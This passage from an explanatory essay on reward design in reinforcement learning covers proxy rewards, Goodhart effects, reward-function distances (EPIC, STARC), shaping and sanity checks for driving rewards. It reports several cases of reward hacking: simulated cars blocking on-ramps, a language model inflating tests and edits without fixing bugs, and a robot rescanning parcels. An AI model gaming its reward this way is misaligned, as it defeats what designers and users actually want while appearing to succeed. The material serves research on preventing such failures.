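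One of their environments is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars help to regulate the flow. The true reward is shorter commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. But automated cars trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, which let cars on the motorway go faster while everybody on the ramps waited indefinitely.

A high correlation doesn't prevent this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt:

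| Answer | How often the base model gives it | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between proxy and acceptability is about 0.88 over the base model's answers, yet the third answer has the highest proxy reward and is the worst. It barely affects the correlation because the base model rarely gives it. If training makes the model always give it, average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

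Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain that takes such rare behaviour into account:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation, and both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's, and it becomes very large when the new policy concentrates on states or actions that were rare under the base policy. If the model switches to always giving the first answer, χ² is about 1 and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.55 standard deviations; the actual gain is 1.0. If it switches to always giving the third answer, χ² is 49 and the bound is about −2.4, so it no longer guarantees improvement. The actual change is −2.2.

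This suggests penalising χ² during training. Chatbot developers already use a different penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the two policies give to their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that comparing actions can miss harm that builds up over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patients' glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty instead compares the states that patients reach.

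They tested both approaches in five environments. The table shows the median true reward from five training runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with KL penalty on actions | Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
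| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone gave a worse result than the base policy every time. With the χ² penalty, the result was better than the base policy every time, though in the pandemic simulation it recovered only a small part of the possible gain. Staying close to a mediocre base policy limits what a system can achieve. The table also reports the best penalty strength for each method, whereas a designer who cannot measure true reward would have to estimate that strength. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy for the worst case among all true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy.

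### When the damage is mild or severe

How often a proxy makes large errors also matters. Suppose a company generates thousands of robot policies and picks the one with the highest score, where each score is the policy's true value plus an error. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, a very high score usually means that the policy is good and that the error also raised its score. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that large errors are more common than exceptionally good policies, the winner probably just has a very large error.

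Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes as a system selects for ever higher proxy scores:

- With no Goodhart effect, the proxy remains informative and the goal reaches its maximum.
- With a benign effect, the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the top scores, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- With a weak effect, the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
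- With a strong effect, the expected goal falls to its minimum.

If the goal and the proxy's error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for high proxy scores still improves the goal. For example, if the two are independent and the goal has three times the variance of the error, selecting for scores above a very high threshold m gives an average goal of about 0.75m. Yet the correlation between score and goal among the selected cases approaches zero as m rises. A designer who checks only that correlation could therefore conclude that the proxy has failed when further selection is still useful.

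Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case, in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is low. In one version, the expected goal falls roughly as 1/m² as the threshold m rises, so a threshold ten times higher makes the goal about a hundred times smaller. Earlier work assumed that the error was independent of the goal, and heavier tails then made the damage worse. In this example, lighter tails make the goal fall faster. To predict the damage, a designer therefore needs to know which behaviour the errors favour as well as how large the errors can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that in the worst cases studied, the expected goal falls without limit.

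Some errors in a proxy reward do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward, which makes every value wrong but leaves the ranking correct. It also describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that as optimisation increases, true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall (the familiar single-peaked curve), fall immediately, or fall and then rise.

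The KL penalty used in training chatbots works in theory if the reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

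The amount of data behind a learned proxy also limits how far a system can usefully optimise it. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that a language model's true reward at first rises with the square root of its KL divergence from the base model, then levels off or declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the number of preference comparisons, M, used to train the reward model. With K as the permitted KL divergence, they find that the gain grows roughly as

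√min(log M, K)

The logarithm appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of log n. In their model, if every response is relevant to every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the upper limit on the gain by only about 38%. They recommend increasing K in line with log M, because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks optimising errors in the proxy.

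They tested this with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The comparisons came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the "true" reward. Using a model this way makes precise measurement possible, but people's judgements may contain errors and disagreements that the larger model's judgements don't.

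### Will a learner find the reversal?

A reward function can be hackable even if no learner ever hacks it. The theorem in Skalse and colleagues' paper shows only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Training might never produce either policy, and the difference between them might be tiny. The proxy that counts rooms is hackable over stochastic policies, but a robot with enough battery will clean all three rooms, which is also what the owner wants.

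Skalse and colleagues make this point and call their definition arguably too strict. It treats a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as seriously as one with high proxy reward and low true reward. They say a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change along the way, so it matters little that the dishwashing reward would undervalue this. They suggest weakening the definition by ignoring small losses, or by counting how many pairs of policies the proxy ranks wrongly and how likely training is to encounter them.

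The experiments don't show how common hacking is in practice, because none of them tested a random sample of the rewards that designers use. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues that built proxies by hand and found hacking in five of nine settings. Laidlaw and colleagues found it in all five of theirs, but three of those came from Pan and colleagues' collection of hacking examples, and Leike and colleagues had designed another, the tomato task, to expose a faulty reward.

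Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is stronger than a proof that a reversal exists, because it covers every path that optimisation can take. But it assumes that the robot eventually maximises its proxy. A robot with little ability to change the world may stop while its proxy is still useful, as in the speed example when a reaches 5.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that the danger of a fixed objective depends on the agent's ability. They say that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can typically fix it by changing the objective. They then model very capable agents with a fixed objective based only on outcomes. In this model, most possible outcomes are worth almost nothing compared with the present situation, so an agent that can reach nearly any outcome is likely to do great damage unless its objective contains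 an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe in the model because it can't bring those outcomes about. Limiting the agent's ability by the right amount allows it to do valuable work without causing a catastrophe.

Tests with a weak learner therefore give limited evidence about a stronger one. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which proxy and true reward improved together for a long time, until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. If the parcel company installs a better training algorithm, it will have to retest the same reward function.

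## How can two reward functions be compared?

Retesting a reward function usually means training a new robot on it and watching what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the "rollout method" and describes its faults. The method takes a lot of computation, and bad behaviour may come from failed training rather than a bad reward. Good behaviour can also hide a bad reward. The robot rewarded for keeping left would satisfy the staff until building work blocked its usual side of the corridor.

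An engineer could skip the training and compare the reward function directly with one the company trusts, but subtracting one set of numbers from the other doesn't show whether the two functions rank policies the same way. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers greatly but leaves the ranking unchanged. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 per delivery differ by only 0.02, but under the second the best robot never delivers anything.

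### Different numbers, same ranking

Designers sometimes change the numbers on purpose. A robot that earns points only on delivery may wander for a long time before it earns any, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its "potential", which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. If s′ is the next state, the shaped reward is

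R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the parcel robot moves between a mailroom, a corridor and a desk. It earns 10 points for reaching the desk, which ends the trip, and γ is 0.9. The designer gives the mailroom a potential of 4, the corridor 10 and the desk 0. Stepping from the mailroom into the corridor now earns 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 points instead of 0. Going back earns 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −6.4, waiting in the mailroom earns 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4, and stepping from the corridor to the desk earns 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0. The table compares this with a bonus of 5 points each time the robot enters the corridor from the mailroom.

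| What the robot does | Original return | Shaped return | Return with the plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the desk | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Turns back once, then delivers | 7.29 | 3.29 | 16.34 |
| Walks in and out of the corridor forever | 0 | −4 | 26.3 |
| Waits in the mailroom forever | 0 | −4 | 0 |

Potential-based shaping lowers every return by 4, so the ranking of plans stays the same. But with the plain bonus, the best plan is to walk in and out of the corridor forever. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that lack the potential form.

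Every return falls by the same amount, the potential of the starting state, because the other added terms cancel. When the robot enters the corridor, it gains 0.9 times the corridor's potential. When it leaves on the next step, it loses the corridor's full potential, but discounting makes that loss equal to the earlier gain. The same happens at every other state after the start.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can earn shaping reward, contrary to what people sometimes say. If the mailroom's potential were −10, waiting there would earn 1 point at every step, for a discounted total of 10. But going straight to the desk would also earn 10 extra points, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

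If episodes end, the final state must have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. If the desk had a potential of −20 instead, going straight there would return −11.2 and waiting forever would return −4, so the robot would stay in the mailroom.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, if the designer knows nothing more about the environment, the only changes to the reward for moving between states that are sure to preserve the best policy are shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number. A designer who does know the environment can also redistribute reward among the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average stays the same. Suppose the command "right" succeeds with probability 0.8. Giving 1 point whenever the robot issues the command has the same average as giving 1.25 points only when it succeeds.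 The two rewards therefore rank policies identically in this building, though they would differ on a less slippery floor. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theorem that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when shaping, positive scaling and this kind of redistribution can turn one into the other.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

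Gleave and colleagues used the converse to define a distance between reward functions, which they call Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its first step removes any shaping by correcting each reward with averages:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random, whether or not the robot could move from S to S′. If a designer has subtracted a potential Φ(s) from every reward for leaving s, the average reward for leaving s has also fallen by Φ(s), so subtracting that average adds Φ(s) back. The term with s′ cancels the other half of the shaping in the same way, and the last term cancels any constant.

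The step from the mailroom to the corridor earned 0 before shaping and 5 after. If the random draw is equally likely to pick each of the three places, and only the move from the corridor to the desk originally earned a reward, the formula gives the first step a value of 2 under both reward functions. The final step, from the corridor to the desk, earned 10 before shaping and 0 after, and the formula gives it about 5.67 under both.

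EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected reward functions over a "coverage distribution", a chosen mixture of moves. Rescaling a reward function, for example by multiplying it by 100, doesn't change the correlation. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

In one example from the EPIC paper, two rewards for a small grid lead to the same best route along the edge of a cliff if the agent never slips, so the rollout method would find no difference between them. EPIC gives a distance of 0.27. The difference matters if the agent can slip, because one of the rewards then makes a detour worthwhile.

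Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on the regret from optimising the wrong reward. If an agent follows the best policy for R₂ when R₁ is the true reward, it loses at most

16K × ‖R₁‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R₁‖ measures the size of the true rewards. K measures how much more often the best policies make some move than the coverage distribution does. The bound holds even in buildings nobody has tested, because the distance does not depend on the transition probabilities. But it is loose. With ten states, four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 400. If γ is 0.99, a distance of 0.01 then gives a limit larger than any loss the robot could possibly suffer. The result is more useful as a proof that regret shrinks to zero with the distance than as a way of calculating a safe level.

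### STARC: a distance tied to one environment

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound measures the loss relative to the size of the rewards, while a designer wants to know how much of the achievable return could be lost, which can be very different. For example, two reward functions might both give a million points for walking through a wall but have opposite signs for everything the robot can do. EPIC's averages include the impossible move, which dominates the correlation, so the distance is close to zero even though the two functions rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

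EPIC can also give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies identically in a given environment, as it does for the two rewards for the command "right" in that building. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. If the robot lands in a random place whatever it does, all policies earn the same and regret is always zero.

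Skalse and colleagues therefore let the distance depend on the environment. Their Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances that follow the same recipe. The engineer removes shaping and redistribution, divides the result by its size, and measures how far apart the two results are. One way to carry out the first step is to fix any policy π, calculate the value V(s) that it earns from each state, and replace each reward with the average, over possible next states s′, of

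R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

The policy of returning to the mailroom and waiting there earns 0 from everywhere under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, it earns −4 from the mailroom and −10 from the corridor. The formula converts the shaped rewards back to the original ones. The shaped 5 for entering the corridor becomes 5 + 4 − 9 = 0, and the shaped 0 for the final step becomes 0 + 10 + 0 = 10.

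Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss under R₁ when an agent switches from one policy to another that R₂ ranks at least as high. The loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst returns possible under R₁. This upper bound covers every such switch, while Gleave and colleagues' bound covers only the best policies. For some switch, the loss is also at least another constant times the same two quantities. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Up to constant factors, the distance equals the angle between the two rewards once the engineer has removed the harmless differences. This angle is the compass error from the discussion of Goodhart's law.

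The lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies and, as with hackability, training may never produce them. The guarantee also applies only to the environment where the engineer measured the distance, so the parcel company would have to measure it again for the hospital.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances predict regret by comparing 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Measuring size and distance differently raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. With EPIC's version of the first step, one unsuitable combination of size and distance measures lowered the correlation to 0.052.

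They also estimated distances, on a scale from 0 to 2, by sampling in a simulated robot arm. The estimate was 0.90 for a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping, although the exact distance is 0. It was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but sampling noise inflated the numbers. An engineer could use such estimates to choose between candidates but not to decide whether a candidate is close enough to the true reward.

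### Small errors on the data, large losses in use

Researchers can check a reward function learned from data by measuring its error on recordings held back from training. Skalse and colleagues note that low error shows accuracy only for behaviour like that in the recordings, and that optimising the reward function changes the behaviour.

Suppose the parcel company has recordings of 10,000 steps, and in one of them the robot scans a parcel it has already delivered. That step is worth nothing, but the learned reward gives it 50 points. The learned reward is correct for the other 9,999 steps, so its average error is 0.005 points per step. But a robot trained on it will scan the same parcel all day. Recording a million steps of the same kind of behaviour would leave the average error about the same, because about one step in 10,000 would still be a repeat scan. In EPIC's bound, K would have to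 be at least 10,000 to cover a robot that only rescans parcels.

Gleave and colleagues measured a similar case in a simulated maze, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They compared the true reward with four rewards learned from synthetic data and with "Mirage", a reward they designed to defeat the comparison. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward for three coverage distributions, and the average true return of agents trained on that reward.

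| Reward function | Distance, random movement | Distance, expert routes | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | −5.2 |
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
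| Mirage | 0.017 | Below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than every learned reward when the comparison uses only random movement or only expert routes, yet agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Only a mixture of the two reveals the problem, because the expert often gets round the wall and random movement then strays from the route to the goal. Mirage was designed to fail, so it shows only that the failure is possible, but the rewards inferred from demonstrations failed without anyone designing them to. The agents that learned alongside those rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the finished rewards moved differently and scored far lower.

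For the other rewards, a small distance did predict good training, even in a second maze where the wall was in a different place and agents trained in the first maze ran straight into the wall.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's averages include moves that never appear in the training data, where a learned reward's values may be inaccurate. Restricting the comparison to possible moves reduces this problem, but the result then depends on the environment, unlike EPIC's.

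### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

EPIC and STARC compare a candidate with another reward function. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, instead compare it with a person's ranking of trajectories, which are recorded or imagined courses of events. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes each pair that the person has ranked, checks which of the two has the higher return, and calculates

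(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's and the reward's rankings, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In their example, a reward function gives a car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of a safe trip with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 9 − 5 = 4 points on average, more than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward function orders the other five of the six pairs as most people would, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, even though the error on this one could kill somebody.

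In the corridor task, staff want the robot to keep to the same side throughout. No Markov reward can express this task, and for the same reason every Markov reward has a coefficient of 0, except those that rank all four policies equally, which have no score. An engineer who cannot raise the score by changing the reward values therefore has reason to suspect that the formalism cannot express the task.

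Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged only if the two trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. In the three-place example, a delivery originally returns 10 if it starts in the corridor and 9 if it starts in the mailroom. Shaping changes these returns to 0 and 5, which reverses the ranking.

They tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning, who chose between ready-made reward functions for a small grid world. The agent must spend as much time as possible not hungry, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. Their average rating of mental workload,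 on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with both.

Participants believed that the ranking came from an expert, but the researchers had generated it from the task's own performance measure, which they also used to grade the choices. The study therefore shows that people can use the coefficient when the ranking behind it is right. It provides little evidence about rankings by people who are unsure or mistaken, and the time saved does not account for the time it takes to make a ranking.

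A second experiment came closer to ordinary reward design. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Each participant saw 15 of the 148 pairs of video clips that one of the researchers had compared by eye, along with the return their current weights gave each clip. Six participants also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six participants' rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and the standard errors were about 20 percentage points. Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the paper also gives a smoothed version of the coefficient that a program can maximise directly.

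### When can a model of the world leave something out?

The company also simplifies its model of the building, and "value equivalence" is a corresponding test for what the model may leave out. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) starts from the Bellman update, the basic step by which planning methods calculate values. Given a policy and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the update of a state is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and functions if they give the same update in every state for each policy and function in the set.

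Suppose the robot loses 1 point for stepping out of a lift and is equally likely to end up on the left or right of the corridor, while the model always puts it on the left. If both sides are worth 10 points and γ is 0.9, the update is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 in both the building and the model, so the error is harmless. If a wet floor reduces the right side's value to 6, the two sides average 8 and the correct update is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, but the model still gives 8.

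Each policy or function the engineer adds rules out more models, and including all of them leaves only a perfect model. Grimm and colleagues also prove that a model chosen because it best predicts the next state may fail the test even when an equally simple model would pass. A model with little capacity can use it up on details that are easy to predict but don't affect value.

Requiring the updates to match for every function is stricter than planning needs. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm and colleagues require only that the model give each policy its correct value. Many models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, because a model may predict anything about parts of the state that never affect any policy's value, such as the background of an image. The best policy in any of these models is also the best policy in the environment. Checking only the deterministic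 policies is enough to ensure this, but leaving out even one can break the guarantee if it is the only optimal policy.

The paper also shows that MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that plans with a learned model, can be understood as approximately minimising errors in these values. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such a model can predict value correctly even when it predicts observations incorrectly.

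### Every comparison needs a reference

Calculating an EPIC or STARC distance from the true reward requires having the true reward function. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient requires a ranking by someone whose judgement the company trusts, and value equivalence takes the reward function as given, including its omissions. When the adequacy of a reward is in doubt, the reference needed for comparison is usually missing. If the parcel company already had a reward function that correctly weighed delays against disturbances, it could train the robot on that function.

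Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest using a reference reward instead. The company could pay once for a large set of human judgements and train the reference on it. Because EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, a candidate's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the reference plus the reference's distance from the true reward. But estimating that second distance again requires some access to the true reward.

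The other suggestion is to train reward models by several methods and see which models cluster together, on the grounds that models in agreement are more likely to be right. This is reasonable when the methods make independent mistakes. If all the models are trained on the same staff survey, they can agree closely and all fail to account for visitors.

Human rankings have a similar weakness. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what people believe. A ranking also covers only what the recordings show, so staff who watch silent videos cannot penalize a robot for beeping.

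Comparing two reward functions can be useful even when neither is trustworthy. If two engineers write reward functions separately and the STARC distance between the functions is large, the lower bound guarantees that the functions seriously disagree on some pair of policies. The engineers can look for such a pair, show both behaviours to the staff and ask which they prefer. But if both engineers forgot about annoyance, the distance may be close to zero, and the comparison will give them no reason to ask.

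## What checks can a designer run on a reward function?

A designer without a trusted reward function for comparison can still test a new one against judgements that almost everybody shares, such as that a car should stay parked rather than drive to a certain crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight "sanity checks" based on such judgements and on common mistakes. It applies them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examines ten of these in detail, mostly with help from the researchers who wrote them. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

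### Rewarding results or methods

A designer can find unsafe shaping by asking whether each term in the reward function measures a result people want or a behaviour the designer expects to produce that result. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded behaviour, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or overtaking, and two more arguably did. Such terms can discourage safe driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

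Shaping is safe if it provably leaves the best policies unchanged, as potential-based shaping does. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 publications in detail, and none of the eight separated its shaping terms from the true reward or offered such a guarantee. One team reported that its racing car took a poor path partly because it always tried to stay in the centre of the track, which the reward encouraged.

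*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure with a 14-billion-parameter language model that engineers were training to fix software bugs. The model never earned the reward for a real fix, so it had nothing to learn from. The engineers added points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a change, which kept the training going, but the model edited more files and ran more tests without fixing the bugs. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that each added shaping term is something else a policy can exploit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* suggests first checking tasks where an agent can reach its goal only rarely but can often visit the states that lead to it, because the risk is greatest there.

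Knox and colleagues follow the standard textbooks, which advise designers to reward results and leave the method to the agent. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) instead treats reward hacking as a reminder to specify how the agent should achieve the result. The two pieces of advice are compatible if people care about the method for its own sake. "Without bothering people" describes how the parcel robot should deliver, but the staff also want it, so it belongs in the true reward. The shaping check won't reveal that it is missing, because the designer examines only the terms already in the reward function.

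### Comparing a crash with staying parked

A designer can also pick two sequences of events that people would clearly rank and calculate which has the higher return. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. They did this for nine of the ten papers, leaving out one whose task seems to make collisions impossible. The drive that ends in a crash had the higher return in seven of the nine.

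The table shows five of the nine, along with the return for arriving safely.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Planning manoeuvres in a town | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, for driving in crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

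CARLA's reward gives 1 point per metre, so half of a one-kilometre trip earns 500 points, while the term for collision damage subtracts at most 0.00002 of a point. (For LeTS-Drive, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, but their formula for the reward gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to the risk threshold they publish.)

Designers can use the same method to test a single term of a reward function. If a term rewards the proportion of the route completed, a taxi that always stops exactly halfway gets the same average reward from it as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi, as most passengers probably would, so this measure of progress is faulty.

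One pair of situations ranked in the wrong order is enough to prove that a reward function has a fault, but not to show how much damage the fault will do. Comparing pairs can't reveal a fault that affects only situations nobody thought to compare.

### How much risk does the reward accept?

A reward function can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still accept far too many crashes. Suppose a safe trip earns 1 point, staying at home earns 0 and a crash earns −C. If the probability of a crash is q, driving earns on average

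(1 − q) × 1 − q × C

which is above 0 whenever q is less than 1/(1 + C). With C = 99, the reward function ranks driving above staying at home for any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in a hundred.

To compare the threshold with real accident rates, Knox and colleagues convert it into distance per crash. At the threshold, the car completes C safe trips for every crash. They assume that the crash happens halfway through a trip, so the distance per crash is (C + 0.5) times the trip length. For 10 km trips, C = 99 corresponds to a crash every 995 km.

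They compare the reward functions with a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. None of the nine required a car to be safer than that driver. The most cautious, LeTS-Drive's, accepted a crash every 1.02 km, which they say is 2,000 times as often as they estimate the drunk teenager crashes. This implies that the teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km, so the reward function with C = 99 would accept a car that crashes twice as often. They also used an estimate by Peck and colleagues that drinking multiplies the risk of a crash by 37, which puts a sober teenager at very roughly 75,000 km per crash. For a reward function to require that level of safety on 10 km trips, C would have to be about 7,500.

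The comparison is rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, while a simulated collision may be a scrape, and because Knox and colleagues had to assume some trip lengths. One of the nine reward functions was also for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. But these uncertainties are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold gap.

Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy crash penalty can teach a beginner never to drive. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

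The same calculation works for the parcel robot. Suppose a successful trip earns 40 points, staying in the mailroom earns 0, and a trip on which the robot knocks somebody over earns −500. The robot earns more on average by going out than by staying in as long as it knocks somebody over on fewer than 40 of every 540 trips, or about 7%. At 40 trips a day, that threshold is almost three people a day. A designer who chose −500 because it sounded severe would probably reconsider the penalty.

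The designer still has to find the right number. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, since governments already put a price on small risks of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million. If a trip is worth $20 to the passenger, the penalty for a crash that kills one person should equal the reward for 580,000 trips. Other terms, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, are harder to price.

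### Loopholes, omissions and missing details

The remaining check for definite faults requires a trained agent. If the agent does something undesirable, the designer calculates the return for what it did, then for the same course of events without the bad behaviour. If the return is higher with the bad behaviour, the reward function encourages it. Otherwise the fault is probably in the training. This check finds only the loopholes that this agent has discovered. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant ones in the driving papers, perhaps because the researchers had already tuned their reward functions to remove them.

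The designer can check for omissions by comparing the reward function with a list of everything people might want from the system. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Official safety measures such as miles per collision cover only two of these eight. The designer should also check for double counting. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car. A checklist includes only the concerns somebody has thought to add, so the parcel company should also ask the receptionist what is missing.

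Finally, a designer should be able to write down the whole problem, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly stated all of these and the reward function. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox treats discounting as a separate source of misalignment, and CIRL, one of the ten driving systems, shows why it might be. At 60 km/h, CIRL earns about 60 points every tenth of a second and loses 100 points for hitting a vehicle. Its discount factor is 0.9 per tenth of a second, so the penalty for a collision five seconds away counts as 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a point. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations because they regard it as part of the training method, but an agent that discounts its rewards will act on the discounted penalty.

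### What happens when designers tune by trial and error?

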